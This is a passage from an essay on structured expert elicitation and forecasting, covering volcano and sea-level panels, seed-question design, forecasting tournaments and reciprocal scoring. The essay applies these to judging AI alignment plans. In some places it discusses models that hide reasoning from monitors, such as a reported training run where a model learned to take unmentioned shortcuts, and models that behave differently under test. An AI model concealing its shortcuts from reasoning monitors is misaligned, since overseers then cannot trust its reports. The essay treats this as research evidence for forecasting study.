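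These results support the procedure as a whole, including the data, the discussion and the repeated meetings. They don't show that the weights helped, because neither account compares the forecasts with an equally weighted pool. The advisers' weights were based on their answers to questions about quantities, but the advisers were now forecasting events, and Hanea and Nane see no general reason to trust that weights carry over from one to the other. The Montserrat panel made useful forecasts despite this. Tadini (2022), in *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano*, calls Montserrat the classic example of success in a volcanic crisis, and that seems fair.

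### Ice sheets in 2013

Greenland and Antarctica hold enough ice to raise the sea by about 65 metres. Computer models predict surface melting fairly well, but are worse at predicting how fast glaciers will slide into the sea or whether parts of West Antarctica could become unstable. So for *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 glaciologists to answer questions. Fourteen did so in 2010, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012.

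Each expert estimated how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would be raising sea level in 2100. The pooled median for the three combined was 5.4 mm a year, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. To calculate the total rise, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would increase linearly from 0.9 mm a year in the previous decade. This gave a median rise of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The median was well above the 2007 estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

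They based the weights on only four seed questions, and said that more would have been better. It is hard to identify an overconfident expert with so few. Suppose two of the four true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, one above and one below, and the other two fall inside, one above the expert's median and one below. The expert still gets a calibration score of 0.25. With 16 questions and the same proportions, the score would be about 0.001.

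The weights mattered a great deal for the question of whether the recent loss of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica was part of a long-term trend or just natural variability. The experts' combined probability of a trend was about 60% in both surveys with equal weights, but 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012 with performance weights. In 2018, experts answering a similar question attributed about 87% of Greenland's recent changes and about 49% of West Antarctica's to outside causes such as warming. The equally weighted answer looks better in hindsight, although the 2018 question was worded differently and its answers are later opinion, not an observed outcome.

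### The dispute over the upper tail

In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, de Vries and van de Wal (2015) objected to the upper end of the range, which matters most to people who design sea walls. The experts had given rates for each of three ice sheets in a single year, but the headline figure was a total for all three over 90 years. To calculate that total, Bamber and Aspinall had to make their own assumptions about how the ice sheets' contributions were correlated, how the rates would grow, and what shape each distribution had.

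The shape of the distribution mattered most. Bamber and Aspinall used lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail and a lowest possible value. That lowest value has to be below zero, because an ice sheet could gain ice and lower the sea level, but the experts had never given one. De Vries and van de Wal showed that the choice of lowest value affects the top of the distribution much more than the bottom, because the curve must still pass through the three values the experts did give.

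| Treatment of the same experts' answers | Rise by 2100 with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall's published result | 84 cm |
| Performance weights, with a curve that fits all three values exactly | 117 cm |
| Performance weights, with the lowest rate set at −3 mm a year | 70 cm |
| De Vries and van de Wal's own method, which treats experts equally | 53 cm |

They proposed the 53 cm figure because the experts disagreed strongly about the upper end, and a few with very high estimates also had high weights. Their method reports a band of opinion around each estimate, and the band for 53 cm ran from 38 to 77 cm.

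Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that this method amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, which had given poor calibration in many earlier studies. They also corrected de Vries and van de Wal's mistaken belief that the experts' ratings of their own expertise affected the weights. On the shape of the distribution, they said that the software had fitted the curves without anyone needing to choose a lowest value, though other choices were possible.

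The reply is a good argument against the 53 cm, but it does little to defend the 84 cm. The 70 cm and the 117 cm come from the same performance-weighted answers, so evidence about the classical model's weighting of experts can't help decide between them. The analysts made that choice, either directly or through their software. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* similarly finds that, for Antarctica alone, projections depend considerably on how analysts interpret the experts' answers, particularly in the tails.

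In their rejoinder, *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall and R. M. Cooke*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) pointed out that only five of the 13 experts had more than negligible weight. They also could not reproduce the pooled figures from the published tables, even with equal weights. The reason may be that they averaged the experts' values, whereas the classical model averages whole distributions. Either way, a result that two competent reviewers could not reproduce falls short of Cooke's own requirement of accountability. Their simplest suggestion was that Bamber and Aspinall should also have asked the experts directly for the total rise, which would have tested all the steps in between.

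### A larger panel in 2018

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held two workshops in early 2018, in Washington and near London, and published the results as *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). Twenty-two experts answered 16 seed questions. The analysts left out two experts who had misunderstood the questions or the baseline.

The new design dealt with several of the earlier problems. Experts estimated how much snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea would each contribute by set dates under two paths of warming. Fixing the paths kept the experts' views about emissions and climate policy out of the answers. They also estimated how the contributions depended on each other. For example, each expert gave the chance that, if the flow of ice from Greenland was above their 95% value, melting would be too.

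That last question matters because extreme values can occur together even when ordinary values are only loosely related. Bamber and colleagues give an example in which ten correlated quantities have a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a certain total, but an analyst who treated them as independent would put the chance at about one in a trillion. The effect was much smaller for the ice sheets, where including the dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Analysts could similarly ask alignment researchers how likely monitoring is to miss a deceptive model if audits have already missed it.

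| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 5% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Only the eight of the 20 experts with calibration scores above 0.01 received any weight, and two of those eight received 58% of it. The usual cut-off would have given those two all the weight, so the analysts chose a looser one to represent more views.

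Among the eight experts, the choice of weights made little difference. For 5 °C of warming, performance weights gave a median of 43 cm and an upper value of 170 cm, while equal weights gave 46 cm and 179 cm. These figures are before adding about 8 cm for the rate at which the ice sheets were already losing ice. Dropping the poor scorers had a bigger effect. In a separate calculation that ignored dependence, all 20 experts with equal weights gave a median of 81 cm, and the top two gave 51 cm. This fits evidence from other panels that seed questions are better for identifying bad forecasters than for ranking good ones.

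The two workshops also served as a rough check on each other. For 5 °C, again without the 8 cm, the American panel's median was 48 cm and the European panel's 42 cm. For 2 °C, the medians were 21 cm and 11 cm. Bamber and colleagues call the general agreement good, which is reasonable for 5 °C but generous for 2 °C. The same team ran both workshops with the same questions, so a flaw in the design would have affected both.

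### What the IPCC did with the result

According to the University of Bristol, Aspinall had criticised the IPCC for concentrating on the "likely" range in its 2013 report, which he said could lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks. The IPCC kept a likely range in its 2021 report, based only on processes in which it had at least medium confidence. For very high emissions, that range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres of total sea-level rise by 2100. The report also added separate projections that drew on the 2019 elicitation and a model of collapsing ice cliffs. The IPCC labelled these low confidence and warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100.

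The IPCC used the elicitation sensibly. Planners with a low tolerance for risk had an upper figure to work with, and it was clearly distinguished from projections with stronger evidence. The IPCC also did not let scores on 16 seed questions raise its confidence in a forecast for 2100.

### Outcomes within a year and outcomes decades away

The seed questions on ice were about recent measurements, such as how much ice Iceland's glaciers had gained or lost in one year. They show which experts judge their own uncertainty about present-day glaciers well, but the upper tail for 2100 depends largely on whether parts of Antarctica become unstable, which nobody has measured on that scale. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that the conditions for sound expert probabilities can be hard to meet for "never-before-observed phenomena driven by poorly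 understood processes". The correlation of 0.988 between the pooled results of the 2010 and 2012 surveys shows that the experts' views were stable, not that they were right, because nearly the same people answered the same questions with little new evidence.

A panel can also do well on seed questions while sharing a false assumption. Aspinall describes an elicitation about XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. An international group of specialists answered 15 usable seed questions, and their weighted estimate was that one American adult in 279 carried the virus, with a range from one in 12 to one in 305,500. Other researchers then showed that XMRV was a laboratory contaminant, so there was no epidemic to measure. The seed questions tested how well the specialists judged uncertainty about viruses, but the target questions were all based on the assumption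 that XMRV was spreading among people.

Forecasting whether an alignment plan will ultimately succeed is much more like forecasting ice sheets than forecasting the Montserrat volcano. Researchers can measure today's AI models, but the outcome depends on systems that don't exist yet and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Alignment is in some respects harder to forecast, because ice obeys known physics even where ice-sheet models are poor, and it doesn't react to being tested, as an AI system might.

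The advisers on Montserrat forecast one year at a time and never had to say whether the island would ultimately be safe. They saw what happened before forecasting again, and officials could move a boundary each time. Many decisions within an alignment plan, such as whether to continue a training run or release a model, could work the same way. A panel advising on those decisions could build a record like the one on Montserrat within a few years.

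## Which test questions could alignment researchers be scored on?

An analyst who wants to weight panel members before they have a forecasting record has to test them on seed questions. Some of the Montserrat seed questions were close to general knowledge. Alignment researchers' frequent new experiments provide plenty of better material, but only some of it would make a fair test.

### What makes a good seed

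A seed question should come from the experts' field and be close to the target question. The experts should be uncertain about the answer, the wording should be precise, and the analyst should have the answer before the study ends.

Almanac questions, such as "What is the population of Venice?", don't work as test questions because they are not from the experts' field. Colson and Cooke report that experts answer them no better than other people. For alignment researchers, a question about the release date of an old model would be an almanac question.

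Seed questions shouldn't test memory. Quigley, Colson and colleagues explain in a chapter of *Elicitation* (Dias, Morton and Quigley, 2018) that experts get frustrated by questions whose answers they feel they ought to remember. The analyst wants to know how well experts judge their own uncertainty, and someone who has just read the relevant paper has no uncertainty to judge.

A seed question is close to the target question if both require similar reasoning. Suppose the target question is whether audits would catch a deceptive model far more capable than today's. The share of planted flaws that auditors find in a test model is a close match, because both questions require experts to compare the auditors' methods with the ways a flaw can stay hidden. Next year's price of computing power is uncertain and easy to check, but it has little to do with audits. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers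 who don't accept the seed questions as a fair indicator will also reject the weights.

Quigley and colleagues distinguish predictions, about things nobody has measured yet, from retrodictions, about data someone has already collected. They also distinguish questions from the target's own domain from questions in an adjacent one. They consider predictions from the target's own domain ideal and retrodictions from an adjacent domain a last resort. They base this ranking on practical experience and acknowledge that there is little research on what makes a good seed question.

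Asking for predictions about experiments that nobody has run also makes it harder for a company to skew an alignment panel's scores. A company that supplies existing results could choose experiments in which its methods worked, and the scores would then favour optimists. An analyst who has to use existing results could draw them at random from a list of everything a team ran in a given period.

### Four places to look

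Quigley and colleagues suspect that when people say seeds are impossible in their field, the real difficulty is often finding an analyst with the skills to write them. They describe four sources that have worked:

- **Future measurements.** A panel on invasive carp in the Great Lakes estimated the 2010 harvest of yellow perch in Lake Erie, which an annual report would later reveal.
- **Unpublished measurements.** A panel on pollution in Chesapeake Bay estimated how much nitrogen had flowed out of a small area during a particular storm. One of the study's collaborators had measured it, and the experts received the rainfall record.
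- **Unfamiliar features of well-known data.** A panel on breastfeeding learned that children in a large American survey had an average vocabulary score of 90.66, and estimated the average for first-born children.
- **Combinations of datasets.** A panel on smoke from the 1991 Kuwait oil fires estimated on how many days in 2001 particle pollution had passed a threshold at one or more of a group of London monitoring stations.

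An alignment panel could use all four. The figures in these examples are invented:

| Source | Seed question |
|---|---|
| Future measurement | Auditors will have three days to look for 20 flaws planted in a test model. How many will they find? |
| Unpublished measurement | A training method cut a small model's rate of deceptive answers from 30% to 12%. A larger model, held out while researchers developed the method, had a rate of 25% without it. What was the rate with it? |
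| Unfamiliar feature | In 9% of a public set of audit transcripts, the model mentions that it may be in a test. What is the share among the longest tenth of the transcripts? |
| Combination | Two companies ran the same 40 deception tests on their last two models. On how many tests did both companies' newer model do worse? |

The question about the held-out model is probably the most useful. Alignment plans usually depend on methods continuing to work when they are applied to a more capable model, and the expert has to judge how much of the effect will carry over. The method cut the small model's rate by 60%. If she expects half of that effect in the larger model, her median will be 17.5%. She doesn't need to know either model well, because the starting rates are in the question.

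The question about two companies is the weakest of the four because it depends partly on how each company chose its tests. It could still be useful for practice. Quigley and colleagues report that a search typically produces 15 to 20 questions. Analysts use the best 10 to 15 in the test and the rest for training, where experts see the true value immediately after answering.

### A seed that expired

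A result that Google published in October 2026 would have made a good seed question a month earlier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

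An analyst with early access could have described the run, given the panel the 11.2%, and asked for the later figure. An expert who expected the penalty to make the model more honest might have answered 3%, 7% and 15%, and the true value would have been far above her range. Another who expected the model to learn to hide its shortcuts might have answered 12%, 30% and 60%. The difference between these two expectations matters for any plan that relies on reading AI systems' reasoning to monitor them.

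The analyst would have needed to specify what counted as a shortcut, who or what decided whether the model had mentioned it, and whether the percentage was a share of all shortcuts or of all tasks. If experts read the question differently, their scores partly reflect the analyst's wording.

Now that Google has published the figure, any panel member may have seen it, and asking them to forget it won't help. Unpublished details of the same run might still work as test questions. For example, if Google also measured the share halfway through training, an analyst could ask for that.

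### How predictable are alignment experiments?

Results that nobody can predict may still make good seeds, because a well-calibrated expert gives wide ranges when little is known. But they can't show which expert knows more, and results that every expert can predict don't distinguish between experts at all.

Some results surprise specialists. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind was surprised to find that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from its initial training on text and its fine-tuning on example answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. A single example is weak evidence, though, because researchers are more likely to write about results that surprised them.

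A laboratory could measure directly how well its researchers predict experimental results by recording their predictions before each experiment, which would take a few minutes each time. The benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers less direct evidence, because it measures whether AI models, given two safety research proposals, can tell which one experienced researchers prefer.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals. They recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal that researcher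 preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of these answers, while Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would match 77%. Fable 5's score is only slightly better than guessing. If the 19 models on the benchmark's chart had all guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance of at least one getting 55 or more of the 92 pairs (60%) right. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence against luck.

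The human figures say more about how hard the judgments are. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability

*a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

An agreement rate of 53% implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and 77% implies about 87%. If researchers share mistaken assumptions, they will agree more often because they make the same mistakes, and their real accuracy will be lower than these estimates.

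Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 53% before and 49% after across all levels of confidence. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases, and a typical pair of proposals would be harder to judge.

### Why expert labels are not the truth

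The answers to pairs like these record which proposal a researcher liked better, and nobody carried out the projects to see which was more useful. Using the pairs as seeds would be convenient because the answers already exist, but an expert scored on them would be given more weight for agreeing with colleagues. Nate Soares, who expects people working on alignment with AIs to converge on wrong answers, might get a low score for disagreement that a fair panel should preserve.

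Other benchmarks have the same difficulty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' soundness ratings to label 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which papers gather citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed measure of research taste. Reviews and citations both measure how other researchers received the work, which is related to its quality but can also reflect fashion.

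The recorded discussions behind TASTE suggest that expert disagreement is better used as a source of seeds. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could settle many of these. Another 21% came from different views about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and tractability, which no experiment could settle. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal.

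### When twenty seeds are worth eleven

The 92 pairs in TASTE involve only 50 proposals, and some appear in ten pairs. Someone who misjudges one of those proposals could get several answers wrong for the same reason. Seed questions that look unrelated can overlap in the same way.

Forecasts about AI are especially prone to it, because one trend affects so many of them. In 2025, forecasters underestimated both the best score on a set of hacking tasks and the revenue of leading AI companies. If most of a panel's seed questions depend on how fast AI improves, one unexpectedly fast year could push nearly all of the true values above the experts' medians.

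The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent. If they aren't, an expert can score badly even when her probabilities are exactly right. Suppose that one trend completely determines the answers to all ten of such an expert's seeds, so that the true values all land in the same bin. There is a 10% chance that they will all fall outside her 90% ranges, and her score will then be less than one in a trillion. Otherwise, they will all fall inside her ranges, on the same side of her medians, and she will score only about 0.001.

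Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, studied less extreme cases. In simulations with independent seeds, 3% to 6% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, close to the expected 5%. With one moderately strong pattern of dependence, the share was 10% for ten seeds and 62% for 100 seeds. In the worst case, it was 68%. The share rose with more seeds because the score is calculated as if each seed were independent evidence.

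Calleo's correction replaces the number of seeds, *N*, with a smaller effective number. To measure dependence, he looks at where each true value falls within an expert's stated distribution, and how strongly these positions are correlated across seeds. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least *ρ*, and experts give the usual three quantiles, then

effective number ≤ *N* / (1 + 0.271 (*N* − 1) *ρ*).

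As *N* grows, this approaches a ceiling of about 3.7 / *ρ*. For a minimum correlation of 0.25, the ceiling is about 15:

| Seeds asked | Most independent seeds they can be worth, if *ρ* is 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 |

An analyst whose seeds all depend on one trend therefore gains very little by writing more of the same kind.

Calleo then estimated the dependence in three real studies whose seeds covered the same kinds of quantity in different regions and periods. In a study of political violence, 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In a study of terrorism and conflict, 18 seeds were equivalent to about 13, and in one on oil and economic growth, 20 were equivalent to about 11. These estimates depend on assumptions about which seeds resemble each other. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 21 seeds were equivalent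 to anywhere from 8 to 15 independent ones.

The correction can change how an individual expert is judged. One terrorism expert's calibration score rose from 0.015 to 0.079 after correction. But it rose to just 0.017 if only seeds about the same type of quantity were assumed to be related, and the data did not show which assumption was right. The political violence panel scored poorly under every assumption. Calleo also recalculated the scores in 45 published studies. About 75% of the experts scored below 0.05 with the usual method, and 53% still did when their seeds were counted as half as many. Dependence between seeds might therefore explain some of the poor scores in other fields, but probably not most of them.

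In its simplest form, Calleo's correction is the same adjustment that narrowed the range of weights on Montserrat, where the analyst scored people as if they had answered fewer questions. Calleo shows how to estimate how many fewer. The correction makes the score a fairer measure of the evidence against an expert, but it doesn't necessarily improve the pooled forecast. In his simulations, pools with corrected weights did about as well as those with the usual weights, or slightly worse, because a score that is too harsh on everyone can still put most of the weight on the right people.

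Any correction based on one set of answers is also limited. If all the true values are higher than the experts estimated, the experts may have been biased, or the world may have surprised even people with sound judgment. Repeating the test would help to tell these apart. An alignment researcher who underestimates AI progress once may have been unlucky, but one who does it three years running probably has a bias that shouldn't be excused.

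It is better to avoid dependence when choosing the seeds. Calleo measures how different two seeds are by counting the attributes on which they differ, such as region, period and type of quantity. For alignment, an analyst could list each seed's company, model, training method and type of failure, then choose seeds that share few of these. The 61% fall and the 36.4% in Google's report came from the same training run, so it would have been better to use only one of them as a seed.

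### Leaks between laboratories

Unpublished results can spread beyond the company that produced them, because researchers change jobs and talk to friends, and some organisations share results deliberately. In December 2025, for example, Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, access to proprietary models, data and ideas. A panel member from the institute might therefore already know the answer to a seed from Google DeepMind.

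Even two leaked answers can greatly increase an expert's weight. In the earlier worked example, three of ten true values fell below Expert B's 90% ranges and two fell above, giving B a calibration score of 0.014. If B had heard two of the answers in advance, and this had moved one value from each end into B's ranges, the score would have been 0.31. With the same information scores, B's share of the weight would have risen from 3% to 43%.

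Experiments that finish after the test are the best protection, because their results can't leak beforehand. A neutral organisation could run some for the panel. For results that already exist, the analyst can ask each expert after the test which ones they had seen or heard about, and drop those seeds for everyone so that the scores stay comparable. This requires spare seeds. The analyst can also publish a cryptographic hash of the seeds and their answers before the test. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal a file's contents but changes if anyone alters the file, so outsiders could later check that the analyst had not rewritten the questions to suit someone.

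### Help from AI during the test

Some people will break a test's limits on AI tools. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, gave about 394 applicants a test of research taste in 2026. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists "Cheated" as one of the possible results, for applicants flagged for misusing AI tools.

How much AI would help depends on the seed. Copying the best model's answers on TASTE would have been only slightly better than guessing. But a model with access to the web could quickly find an obscure published figure, and an AI agent might be able to repeat a small experiment on a freely available model before the session ended. Seeds about unreleased models or private data are safer.

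If experts all consult the same model, their mistakes will also be more alike. Averaging corrects overconfidence largely because experts disagree, so it would then correct less. The analyst could supervise the session and ban AI tools for both seed and target questions. If experts need AI to analyse the targets properly, they should have the same tools for the seeds, so that the scores reflect how they work when making the final estimate. The analyst should also keep a record of what they asked the AI.

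### Knowing today's models too well

An engineer who tests the same model every day may know that it cheats on about 8% of coding tasks. She would do well on a test question about its cheating rate next month, but that wouldn't show she can judge how a new training method will affect the model's successor. Scoring a panel only on such questions would give the most weight to the people with the most access to current models, who are often employees of the company whose plan is under review.

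Giving everyone the baseline removes much of this advantage. The analysts in the carp study supplied earlier measurements for convenience. An alignment analyst could state the current cheating rate and ask only how a specified change in training affects it. Some seed questions should also require extrapolating from a small model to a larger one, or from one company's models to another's. These are closer to what an alignment plan requires, although extrapolating to superintelligence is a much larger jump.

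The analyst could then compare each expert's scores on questions about familiar and unfamiliar models. With perhaps eight questions of each kind, the comparison would be too noisy to reveal much about one person, but a pattern across several panels would be informative. If experts who do well on familiar models do no better than others on unfamiliar ones, analysts should stop using questions about familiar models to set weights.

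## Does accuracy on near-term questions carry over to a plan's final outcome?

Scoring an alignment panel on seed questions assumes that people who do well on questions with known answers are also better judges of whether the plan will ultimately work. Tests of the classical model on held-out seeds can't settle this, because those questions were the same kind as the ones that set the weights. A closer test needs people who have made both short-range forecasts that anyone can now check and long-range estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both in a 2022 tournament.

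### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government tournament on world politics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

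The tournament had 172 questions, ranging from the price of clean hydrogen in 2024 to threats to humanity's survival by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of them had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
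|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If these were four independent events, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' probabilities by about 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single event, the experts' advantage is only about 3 to 1.

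Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than picking the most accurate group would have.

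Participants did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat rules that forecast no change or extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People can do well on such questions mostly by being cautious, so their scores are a poor way to identify who can foresee a break in a trend, and an alignment plan may succeed or fail because of such a break.

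The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Why there might be no correlation

Forecasting benchmark scores and forecasting catastrophes may be different skills, but the tournament could easily have missed a moderate correlation between them because 38 questions measure skill poorly. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If a quarter of the variation in participants' scores came from lasting differences in skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear in the data as only about 0.15.

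Participants may also have been too similar in accuracy. If everyone on a panel forecasts about equally well, differences in accuracy can't explain why one person's estimate of a risk is a hundred times another's. The 0.18 gap is between groups, so individuals could have differed more. But the gap does mean that the scores so far don't show whether to trust experts or superforecasters about the long run.

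Even if skill on near-term questions carried over perfectly, forecasters' accuracy on those questions might not correlate with their estimates of the final outcome. Suppose the right probability for some catastrophe is 3% and all the accurate forecasters say so, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.3% and half say 30%. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between accuracy and the estimates is zero, because the inaccurate forecasters err equally in both directions. An analyst should therefore also check whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more closely than inaccurate ones do.

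Whatever the explanation, weights based on the 38 questions would probably have barely changed the average of the long-run estimates. When weights and estimates are uncorrelated, a weighted average stays close to an unweighted one. The average could move a long way if one or two people got nearly all the weight, as often happens with the classical model, but only because of who those people happened to be.

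### AI progress since 2025

Later evidence comes from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

In one of the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. The score reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, had expected faster progress than most, but he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and the score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

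The panel's experts also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Todd notes that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations for how fluids flow. That summer, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%.

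Even forecasts for the same year sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would take. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP asked about it on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

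Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The median one-year forecast that Epoch AI reported for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right, while LEAP's forecast for 2030 was out of date within about a year. These were different groups of forecasters, but the contrast suggests that accuracy one year ahead doesn't guarantee accuracy five years ahead.

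The results also allow a rough test of whether forecasting skill carries over between subjects. AI improved faster than almost everyone expected, so people with transferable skill should have forecast more progress than others did. Superforecasters, who have stayed accurate about world politics for years, forecast slightly less progress than the experts. Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group systematically expected more progress. Skill at forecasting other subjects therefore seems to have been little help in forecasting AI progress, and skill at forecasting AI progress may be just as little help with alignment.

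If the seed questions were about AI progress, the panelists who expected the fastest progress would have scored best from 2025 to 2026, even if they knew nothing about alignment. They may also be more pessimistic about a plan, because fast progress leaves less time for safety research. Weighting panelists by these scores would then make the panel's estimate more pessimistic, even though the scores wouldn't be evidence that those panelists understood the plan better.

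EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Forecasters who do equally well in the short run can disagree widely about the long run. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own forecasting benchmark. That September, the institute asked four leading models for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050. Their answers, reported in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question a few months earlier.

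### Reciprocal scoring

Since the final outcome will come too late to score anyone, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends scoring forecasters on each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. An organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's answers. The forecasters get their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100.

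Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's median can reward honest work. Suppose both teams have the same evidence, and everyone on the other team is trying to find the right probability. A forecaster who concludes that the probability is 12% has no better guess at the other team's median than 12%. If everyone behaves this way, nobody can gain by changing their approach. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, but there are others. For example, if everyone expects everyone else to answer 50% without thinking, answering 50% earns a perfect score. Karger and colleagues want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

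In a 2021 experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to proper scoring against the true answers, or to no scoring. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than no scoring. It was slightly less accurate than proper scoring, but the difference was not significant. People under reciprocal scoring also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under proper scoring. However, the review points out that participants may have thought the group they were predicting was more skilled than themselves, which would have given them a stronger reason to look for the truth than predicting their equals would.

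The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it can penalise someone for knowing more than everyone else. For example, a superforecaster in 2022 might have had to predict another team's median probability that AI would win Olympiad gold by July 2025. If that median was 2.3% and she reported her own belief of 30%, her squared penalty would be 0.077, while answering 2.3% would carry no penalty. AI did win gold, so scoring against the actual result would give her 30% a penalty of 0.49 and the other team's 2.3% a penalty of 0.95.

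On an alignment panel, reciprocal scoring could discourage insiders from using confidential results that the other team hadn't seen. It also wouldn't penalize a false assumption that both teams shared, like the one the virologists shared when they estimated how many people carried XMRV. Karger and colleagues recommend using such scores cautiously, and trusting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help predict observable facts. But checking the scores against observable facts would again mean relying mostly on near-term questions.

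Readers can also mistake a forecast of other people's opinions for a probability. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. But someone certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" should think it has almost no chance of winning a majority. This objection appears in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its wording.

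### Conditional trees

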